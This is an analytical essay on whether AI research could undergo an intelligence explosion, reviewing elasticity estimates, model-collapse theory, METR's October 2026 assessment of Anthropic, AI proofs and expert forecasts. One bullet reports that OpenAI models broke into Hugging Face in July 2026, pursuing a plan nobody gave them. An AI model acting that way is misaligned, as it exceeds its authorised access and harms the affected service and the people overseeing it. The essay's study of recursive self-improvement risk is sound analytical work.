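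Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in that period. If the companies responded by using far more computing per employee, that would suggest they could replace one with the other. The estimate of 2.58 implies that computing and thinking are strong substitutes, so an explosion remains possible.

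They then counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could afford, instead of its raw computing power. Researchers may have to test an idea at nearly the size of the largest models to know whether it works in them, and those models keep growing. Each unit of computing became cheaper, but each experiment needed so many more units that its price rose faster than wages. With this one change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

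Neither estimate deserves much trust. Both rest on 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they admit that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. A later estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is that OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research and development computing for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. The first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the borderline, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently.

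Those who expect an explosion reply that better researchers would waste fewer experiments and learn more from small ones. That would help, but a one-time gain is not enough. If AI researchers could draw reliable conclusions from experiments a thousandth of full size, the company could run a thousand times as many, but that number would still be a limit unless the AI kept getting better at extrapolating from ever smaller tests. Some algorithms also prove useful only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which each improvement to the algorithms helps only if training computing has grown to match, so with computing fixed, ability stalls however good the algorithms become.

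Experiments take time as well as chips. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) treats intelligence as skill at choosing which idea to test. Suppose one idea in ten is good. A researcher who recognises a good one a tenth of the time, and otherwise picks at random, succeeds in 19 percent of tests. A perfect judge succeeds every time, which is about five times as fast, and greater intelligence cannot improve on that. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect judge needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one. The argument is strong for drugs and materials but weaker for AI software, where tests are digital and a company can run many at once. Luuk accepts that test time limits purely digital work less.

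Human labor could also limit the pace. If AI did nine tenths of the work on a project instantly and humans did the rest at their old speed, the project would take a tenth as long, and running more copies of the AI would not shorten it further. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separately models how better technology lets the same chips do more research and how it shrinks the share of tasks only humans can do. The second effect matters most once the AI is already fast, because only it reduces the remaining human work.

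### Whether there is one thing to explode

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new abilities, given its prior knowledge and the experience it needs, rather than how many abilities it has. As Ord explains, this means measuring ability per unit of input, such as training data or computing power. By this measure, a model that passes a thousand exams after reading most of the internet may be less intelligent than a child who learns a new game in ten minutes. Larger models with more training could then keep gaining abilities without becoming more intelligent.

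People can also choose a measure that makes an explosion appear or disappear. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. As mistakes become rarer, that time can rise rapidly towards infinity, while the share of tasks the system gets right rises only gradually to 100 percent. Reaching infinity would mean that the system had become perfectly reliable at one kind of task, which is useful but not mysterious. Thorstad has a similar worry about claims that AI became 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. That is the figure 25 doublings of hardware capacity would give, and it is hard to say what it means for intelligence.

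But a runaway does not need a single scale of intelligence, because the feedback depends on ability at AI research and can continue while other abilities lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and think it is the more likely kind in the near term, with very fast progress in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and slow progress in messier work. They add that a system built only to improve test scores might find an algorithm that learns from very little data, which would also be progress in Chollet's sense. His objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that an explosion would produce superintelligence in every field, but it does not give much reason to think that AI research could not accelerate.

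The economist Robin Hanson raised a different doubt in a long 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson argued that progress comes from many small improvements by people and companies who trade with and copy one another. A self-improving AI project would have to get most of its tools from the rest of the economy, and its discoveries would leak to competitors. Yudkowsky replied that a system able to redesign its own thinking would not need to wait for trading partners. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain gave one species control of the planet.

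Hanson thought machine intelligence might cut the time in which the world economy doubles from about fifteen years to a matter of weeks. His dispute was over whether one project could leave everyone else behind, which would strongly affect who held power afterwards.

In 2026, AI companies use their own models to improve the next ones, as Yudkowsky expected, but they also depend on chips that other firms make and on money from customers and investors. Cunningham and colleagues model this dependence as a second loop, in which better AI earns more money, the money buys more chips and data, and these produce better AI. This loop could ease a shortage of computing power, but it can run only as fast as people can build factories and data centres. Spending also can't keep growing quickly for long. If a company spent $100 billion in one year and tripled its spending every year after that, its budget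 would exceed world output within seven years. Local opposition can slow the loop too, and it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Models that learn from themselves

Language models can write far more text than people ever will, but training each model on the output of the last would not by itself produce a runaway. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) explains why. Standard training adjusts a model to match the text it learns from, so a model trained on its predecessor's output can at best become an exact copy of the predecessor.

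In practice the copy is worse, because each model sees only a sample of what the previous one could produce, and rare outputs drop out. Zenil and colleagues analyze a simple case in which each generation is N samples from the one before. On average, the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ falls by a fraction 1/N per generation. With 100 samples, a little over a third of the original diversity is left after 100 generations. Real training uses vastly more examples and works differently, so the calculation illustrates the mechanism but does not forecast how fast an actual model would degrade.

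Fresh information can stop the decline, even in shrinking amounts. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that mixes some outside data into every round of training. If the outside share is a half in the first round, then a third, a quarter and so on, the model's original error eventually disappears, even though the share approaches zero. If the share is a quarter, then a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half the error remains. The outcome depends on the total correction over all rounds, so a model that trains mostly on synthetic data does not have to get worse.

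A small experiment used 48 hidden rules, each of which generated a sequence of zeros and ones. A program saw the first eight digits and had 14 rounds to work out the rest. When it added its own guesses to the evidence, it predicted later digits with 53.8 percent accuracy, barely better than chance. When it instead learned one true digit per round, accuracy reached 99 percent if the digit was chosen at random and 100 percent if the program could choose the digit it was least sure of. In all three versions, the program's rule fitted its accepted evidence perfectly throughout, so the fit did not show whether the program was learning.

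This was a search program working on a puzzle, not a language model, but the distinction applies to AI research. A chess program can improve by playing itself because the rules determine who won. Similarly, an AI that writes proofs can use a proof checker, one that rewrites code can time the result, and one that designs experiments can measure what happens. Zenil and colleagues exempt all of these from their objection. Much of the work that AI companies most want to automate can be checked in this way, since a better training algorithm measurably lowers the cost of training.

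The objection is stronger where nobody has a reliable test. Some AI developers might use a second model to judge the first, but both may miss the same errors. Zenil and colleagues measured how 26 language models departed from an ideal predictor and found that models from the same family tended to err in similar directions, though the researchers call this finding exploratory. To improve at everything, an AI would also have to improve its own tests, and it might only make them easier to pass.

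### Sixty years without an explosion

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues from the historical record. As of the end of November 2025, he counts "exactly zero instances" of the intelligence explosion Good described, despite sixty years of effort and hundreds of billions of dollars. He says every experiment in self-improvement made small gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off.

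The sixty years without an intelligence explosion are weaker evidence against Good's claim than they sound. He described what would happen once a machine could design machines better than people can, and no such machine existed in that period to test the claim. The delay does count against dated predictions, such as Vinge's in 1993 that the machine would arrive within thirty years.

El Louadi's two charts also have problems. One shows steady progress from 2012 to 2025 with no sign of acceleration. But he calculated its line from the growth of computing power and a standard formula linking computing to performance, rather than measuring performance, so it could not show any acceleration from AI systems finding better algorithms. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, about 700-fold by 2026.

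The other chart shows that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose almost fivefold. But scores cannot exceed 100, so gains must shrink as models approach it, and a model that goes from 90 to 93.6 has still eliminated more than a third of its mistakes. Rising costs do not rule out a later explosion either, as the arithmetic of Moore's law shows.

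His central factual claim, that no system has kept improving itself without human direction, still held in the autumn of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration on its own, though it appeared to be strengthening. Later events have overtaken several of his other claims:

- **AI has had no effect on AI research.** El Louadi lists the current impact of recursive self-improvement as "none observed". This was already doubtful when he wrote, because Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had found algorithms that cut the training time of a language model by 1 percent. By April 2026 Anthropic's researchers were reporting that AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is probably too high, but not that the true effect is zero.
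- **People make all the research decisions that matter.** In a comparison from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64 percent of the time. Its predecessors from 2025 had managed 50 percent. People still set the goals, however, and El Louadi's narrower claim that no model has invented a new kind of architecture is hard to check from outside the companies.
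- **Current models are narrow and statistical.** The proofs of autumn 2026 make "narrow" hard to defend. Zenil and colleagues, who are sceptics themselves, say that Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra are no longer purely statistical language models, because their developers have combined them with methods that build and test explicit programs.
- **No system has shown strategic awareness.** The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 pursued a plan that nobody had given them. They were not superintelligent, but El Louadi had described the misbehaviour of current models as ordinary statistical error.

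### What would prevent an explosion and what would only slow it

An intelligence explosion would not happen if new ideas became so much harder to find that each doubling of AI's efficiency took at least twice the work of the one before. AI would still speed up research when it took over from people, but the gain would fade. A shortage of computing power would prevent an explosion driven by software alone if extra thinking can do little to make up for a lack of experiments. A slower explosion could still happen if AI companies spent their growing income on more chips, or if AI got better at designing and making them.

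Slow experiments limit the speed of a runaway, and tasks that only people can do would hold it back for as long as any of them remained essential. A model that learns only from itself stalls without outside checks, and other models would tend to progress in fields where checking is easy. If Hanson is right, the acceleration would be spread across many companies, and if Chollet is right, it might not be an acceleration of intelligence. AI research could still speed up in either case.

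Any explosion would also reach a limit eventually. Ord lists several that lie well below the limits of intelligence itself. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use that chip inefficiently. Training data may leave out whole areas of knowledge, especially what people know but never put into words. How much a limit matters depends on how far away it is. If AI could only double its efficiency from its starting point, hardly anyone would call the result an explosion, but a thousandfold gain would allow about ten doublings.

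## What has been measured so far

How close these limits are depends partly on how much AI already speeds up AI research. By December 2026 people had tried to measure this in four ways: the share of code that AI writes, the length of task an agent can finish alone, how much more researchers get done with AI, and how fast the models improve. The growth equation describes how fast the models improve, and the other three measures bear on that only indirectly.

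### Code written by AI

By August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software, according to a company risk report covered in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is the weakest of the four pieces of evidence. Anthropic also said in the report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

The two statements are compatible because writing code is only part of research. Suppose a researcher spends a quarter of each week writing code and the rest choosing experiments, waiting for them and working out what the results mean. If AI did all the coding instantly, its share of the code would be 100 percent, but the researcher would work only a third faster. The share also cannot rise above 100 percent, so once it reaches 95 percent at a company, it can hardly reflect any later acceleration.

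Counting lines of code has a similar problem, since people write more code when it takes less effort. Kwa, of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, argues that the jump in Anthropic's code output does not mean an equal jump in research, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the model behind the argument. One contributor to the discussion of Kwa's argument could test many more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

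In a controlled experiment in early 2025, METR let experienced open-source programmers pick tasks from their own projects, then decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. The tasks with AI took 19 percent longer. METR began a second trial that August, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4 percent less, although in both groups the uncertainty range included no effect.

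By then, however, the programmers did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of them told METR (2026) that they were withholding some tasks from the trial in case they had to do them by hand. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. AI saves the most time on such tasks, so leaving them out removed the best evidence of a speed-up. METR concluded that its estimate was probably too low and was only very weak evidence of the size of the real effect.

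### The length of task an agent can finish

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, rates tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes at a chosen success rate, usually 50 percent. METR's first chart, in 2025, showed this length doubling about every seven months, and it has doubled about every four months among later models.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

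OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

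These figures suggest that in October an OpenAI agent had an even chance of succeeding at a real task of perhaps two or three hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that charts of benchmark results badly overstate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is widening, because benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong while real work is messier. Naam is persuasive that benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work, but the improvement on real tasks is harder to dismiss, because success on the longer ones nearly tripled in seven months. OpenAI cautioned, however, that some of the improvement may come from a change in which tasks its researchers hand over.

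### What researchers get done

In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. The spending shows that researchers value the agents and that the company has plenty of computing power to give them, but it does not show that research became 11 times as fast.

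OpenAI also asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, the pretraining staff credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The staff who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Some researchers complained that agents lacked taste in research, but one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

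Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts this at double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence. It had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in the company's February risk report, saying that the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

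Even an accurate answer could mislead, because people may be reporting how much faster they do a task when the company needs to know how much more valuable their work has become. METR asked about the two separately in a May 2026 survey. An engineer who uses AI to make twenty charts in an hour may have saved two days of work, but if only one of those charts was worth making, the company has gained very little. The speedup can also understate the gain in value, when AI lets people take on more valuable work that would have been too slow to attempt.

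### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of improvement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal records and held about fifteen interviews. They saw figures on training, computing power, headcount and spending on AI agents, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. They did not try these models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

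Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them.

Some of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score designed by the research group Epoch AI to combine results from many benchmarks. METR fitted a trend to the scores, dating models by when most of Anthropic's employees could use them rather than by public release. It found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed,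 the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those alternatives fit the data about equally well.

METR found a speed-up of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

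METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October 2026. If that is right, and the total pace was exactly twice the old one, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest cause. The people doing the work also disagreed about AI's share.

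The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they could exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Anthropic's models already score near the maximum on more and more of these benchmarks. METR also said its estimate might be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and AI was taking over more of the research. METR found no shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information came in.

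Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. This is a real danger if AI development is speeding up. Without the removed evidence, though, the public has to take the central judgement on trust, and METR itself said that people had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

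### The August risk report and the threshold

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR read, was less definite. The company's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public wording was accurate on that indicator, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a speed-up of 1.3.

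In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. Anthropic's best task-based tests did little to settle this because the models were doing so well on them that the results were no longer informative, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

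In its review of the February report, METR warned that Anthropic was overlooking the possibility that AI might substantially speed up research well before it could do all of it. METR says this is what happened. In October, people were still running the research at Anthropic, mostly with AI as an assistant, and AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies whether the company observes such a speed-up or expects one. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Acting on an expectation is more cautious, since safeguards that wait for proof may come too late. But the statement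 did not settle whether Anthropic had already met the threshold in July. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had read the same policy and thought it had.

### Mathematics as a test case

The pace of progress in mathematics can be measured without any company's private data. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on the forum LessWrong in early December 2026, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of proofs by AI. That was more than from 1992 to 2025, when the most solved in a single year was four.

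AI Impacts' older *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives a similar sense of scale. It estimates that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half are still open a century after being proposed. At that rate, mathematicians would settle about a third of a problem out of every hundred in six months. AI Impacts warns that its sample has various biases, but the estimated rate would have to be about ninety times too low for 32 to be an ordinary result.

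The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. That count doesn't show how many were newly solved, because for some of them people had only rediscovered or verified a solution that was already years old.

Announcements by AI companies have a different weakness, as they tend to leave out failures. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding them took about $2,000 of computation at OpenAI's prices. Understanding AI, a newsletter, guessed that the model had solved at most 1 to 5 percent of the conjectures it tried. If each failure cost as much as each success, the whole search would have cost at least $40,000 to $200,000, which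 is still cheap for ten open problems. A fixed list like djbinder's avoids this weakness because its result includes the 68 problems that remain open.

Only 68 problems remain on the list, so a gain of 32 can be repeated at most twice, and those left may well be the harder ones. The rapid progress of that half-year shows how quickly a field can change once AI becomes good enough at it, but it doesn't follow that the rate will hold or rise.

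AI progress in mathematics was so fast partly because computers can check proofs. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success, works best on tasks that can be checked this way. A system that succeeds once in fifty attempts is useful if a program can discard the failures, but nearly useless if an expert has to read every attempt. *AI #196* by thezvi reports that after Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The checker could test each shorter version without a mathematician reading it.

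Choosing a research direction is much harder to learn this way, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good, and even then nobody knows how the alternatives would have turned out. The 2026 results give reason to expect rapid gains in the parts of AI research that are easy to check, such as finding cheaper training methods, but are weaker evidence about whether AI can decide which methods are worth looking for.

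### One doubling or a speed-up that keeps growing

METR's estimate of a doubled pace is compatible with either a steady pace or an accelerating one. Suppose two companies both reach twice their old pace on the same day, and one stays there while the other's pace doubles every year. After three months, the steady company has made six months' worth of progress at the old rate and the accelerating company about six and a half. METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 is far too wide to detect that difference. After three years, the steady company has made six years' worth of progress and the accelerating one about twenty.

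The pace of AI progress has roughly doubled before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. A new method can speed up progress even if AI did none of the research. METR's baseline for Anthropic falls almost entirely after that change, so the doubling METR measured is probably a separate one.

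Estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic rose during the autumn. thezvi notes that the company put it at 1.5 times or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5, then at about 1.7 with Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure of 1.9 came within about six weeks of the first. The rise may not mean that the speed-up is growing, because the figures largely cover the same months, the later ones add newer models, and all of them lie within METR's confidence interval. The newer models make a lasting change of pace more likely than a single jump, because progress stayed on the steeper line after the first fast model.

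More data on the same index would help if analysts account for how they collect it. Epoch AI has tested eight growth curves, from a straight line to the most explosive, against records of AI performance. It also prepared the data in several ways, partly because companies can seem to be progressing faster when they are only releasing models more often. Combining companies' figures can also mislead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Much of that apparent acceleration occurred because Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total.

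Benchmarks run out of hard questions, so a measure that models take longer to max out might be better for tracking long-run progress. In November OpenAI published the history of its pretraining perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and called on other companies to do the same. If every company reported perplexity and the computing power behind each model, outsiders could see whether methods were improving at a steady or increasing rate.

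It would also matter whether each new model contributed more to research than the one before, and whether the time between generations was shrinking, which is decisive in Ord's analysis. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. The dates alone do not give the generation time, because a model ready in September can have had little part in designing one ready in October. Companies would have to report which models did which research, and how much longer it would have taken without them. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress and its forecasts for a future model. These come closer to that information than anything public, but Anthropic removed the details from the published report.

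## What AI researchers and forecasters expect

Because public data cannot yet show whether AI research will keep accelerating, much of the debate relies on expert opinion. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from nonprofits and the rest of the industry.

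Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other risk worse. For example, if AI will eventually help people design weapons, faster research would make that happen sooner. In 17 interviews, people worried that regulators and the public would adapt too slowly. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

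Researchers who took the risk seriously did not necessarily expect explosive growth. In 16 interviews, researchers gave technical reasons to doubt it, most often a shortage of computing power. Fifteen people distinguished carrying out research from coming up with good ideas for it, and many of them thought coming up with ideas would be harder for AI.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would overcome. The academics remembered decades of broken promises about AI, and one said that colleagues might treat a person who raised the subject as a crackpot. Company staff had seen models do things that critics had recently called impossible. Some of the difference probably existed before they took their jobs, since people who believe in rapid progress are more likely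 to join these companies.

### What 25 interviews can show

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to take part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops on related subjects, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. People who have written about a danger, or who will spend an hour discussing it, are more likely than their colleagues to think it important, so the result does not mean that 80 percent of AI researchers agree. One PhD student in the sample doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem.

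The interviewers asked for recommendations of people who might disagree, which widened the range of opinions but did not make the sample representative. One of their first questions was how the researcher expected AI to accelerate AI research, a wording that assumes some acceleration.

Sorting the answers also involved judgement. Field alone identified the themes, and Anthropic's Claude classified each person's position on several questions. According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly keep their most capable research systems for internal use, but in Claude's classification only half of the 20 people with a clear answer did. The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

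### The same future, 56 years apart

AI Impacts has put nearly the same questions to much larger groups since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the newest round, published in September 2026. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less. The answers date from December 2024, so they predate the advances of 2025 and 2026.

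AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the year by which there would be a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), nearly all the questions matched those of earlier rounds, so new wording does not explain why the date moved closer. But repeated shifts in the same direction are a reason to be suspicious of the forecasts, because people who expect to shorten their estimate again next year should already have shortened it.

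AI Impacts also asked when machines could automate every occupation. In the 2024 round the date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply. The two dates should be close together, because occupations consist of tasks and machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The gap is much larger than any change in the dates between rounds, and AI Impacts does not know why. One possibility is that the word "occupation" makes people picture a nurse or a judge, and they doubt that anyone would want a machine in that role.

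In the survey's most quoted result, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. The mean was 18.3 percent, because about a quarter of researchers gave a chance of 25 percent or more. The question also covers futures in which people survive under machine control, so neither figure is an estimate of extinction alone.

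Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that the median researcher in that survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI's models solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. The median forecast was 28 years too late on a question so close to the researchers' own field, which is a good reason not to rely on their other dates.

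The most recent survey is much smaller. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 26 percent, or 27 researchers, said recursive self-improvement already existed, and another 21 percent expected it within two years. Cybernews counted any system that helps create a better version of itself, which could then continue the process with little human involvement. Researchers who agree about what AI does today could still answer differently, depending on what they count as little involvement.

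### A panel that forecasts its own opinions

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed the same panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

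The Institute defined AGI strictly. To qualify, a system must be on sale and must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel might take years to agree that a system had met this standard.

Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, experts gave a 50 percent chance that it arrives by 2050 and a 75 percent chance that it arrives by 2065. They also gave a 20 percent chance that it would not arrive before 2100. Including that possibility, their forecast reaches 50 percent in roughly the late 2050s rather than in 2050.

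When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its LEAP panel, it reported that experts gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23 percent chance. It had actually asked them what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. A panelist who expected a quarter of the others to choose "rapid" would answer 25 percent, even if he thought rapid progress was impossible. After readers objected, the Institute corrected both its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

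The panel's view of AI's long-term importance is less sensitive to this problem. The Institute asked how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale where electricity is level 8, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10. Experts gave level 8 a 35 percent chance, level 9 a 24 percent chance and level 10 an 11 percent chance. Level 10 comes closest to a singularity, so the panel took the possibility seriously but did not expect it. Among those who answered twice, nine months apart, the average rating rose by only 0.2 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

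AI progress on some tests appears to be faster than experts expected. Experts in a survey that closed in May predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person about 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. METR had already measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

### How the forecasts turned out

In October 2026 Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the panel, scored 18 months of such forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted more progress than most people, expecting AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning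 a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the total passed $100 billion in July.

Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median predictions with results at the end of 2025. The prediction for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The forecasters were also nearly right about a test of AI research engineering, but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

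Todd attributes his errors to the rate of progress he assumed. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he chose a rate between the old and new trends. Such an error is barely noticeable after three months but enormous after two years. Some cautious forecasts were right, however. Todd and most others correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by late 2026.

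Eighteen months of underestimates do not show that today's forecasts are too slow as well, because many people have since changed theirs.

### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's doubts

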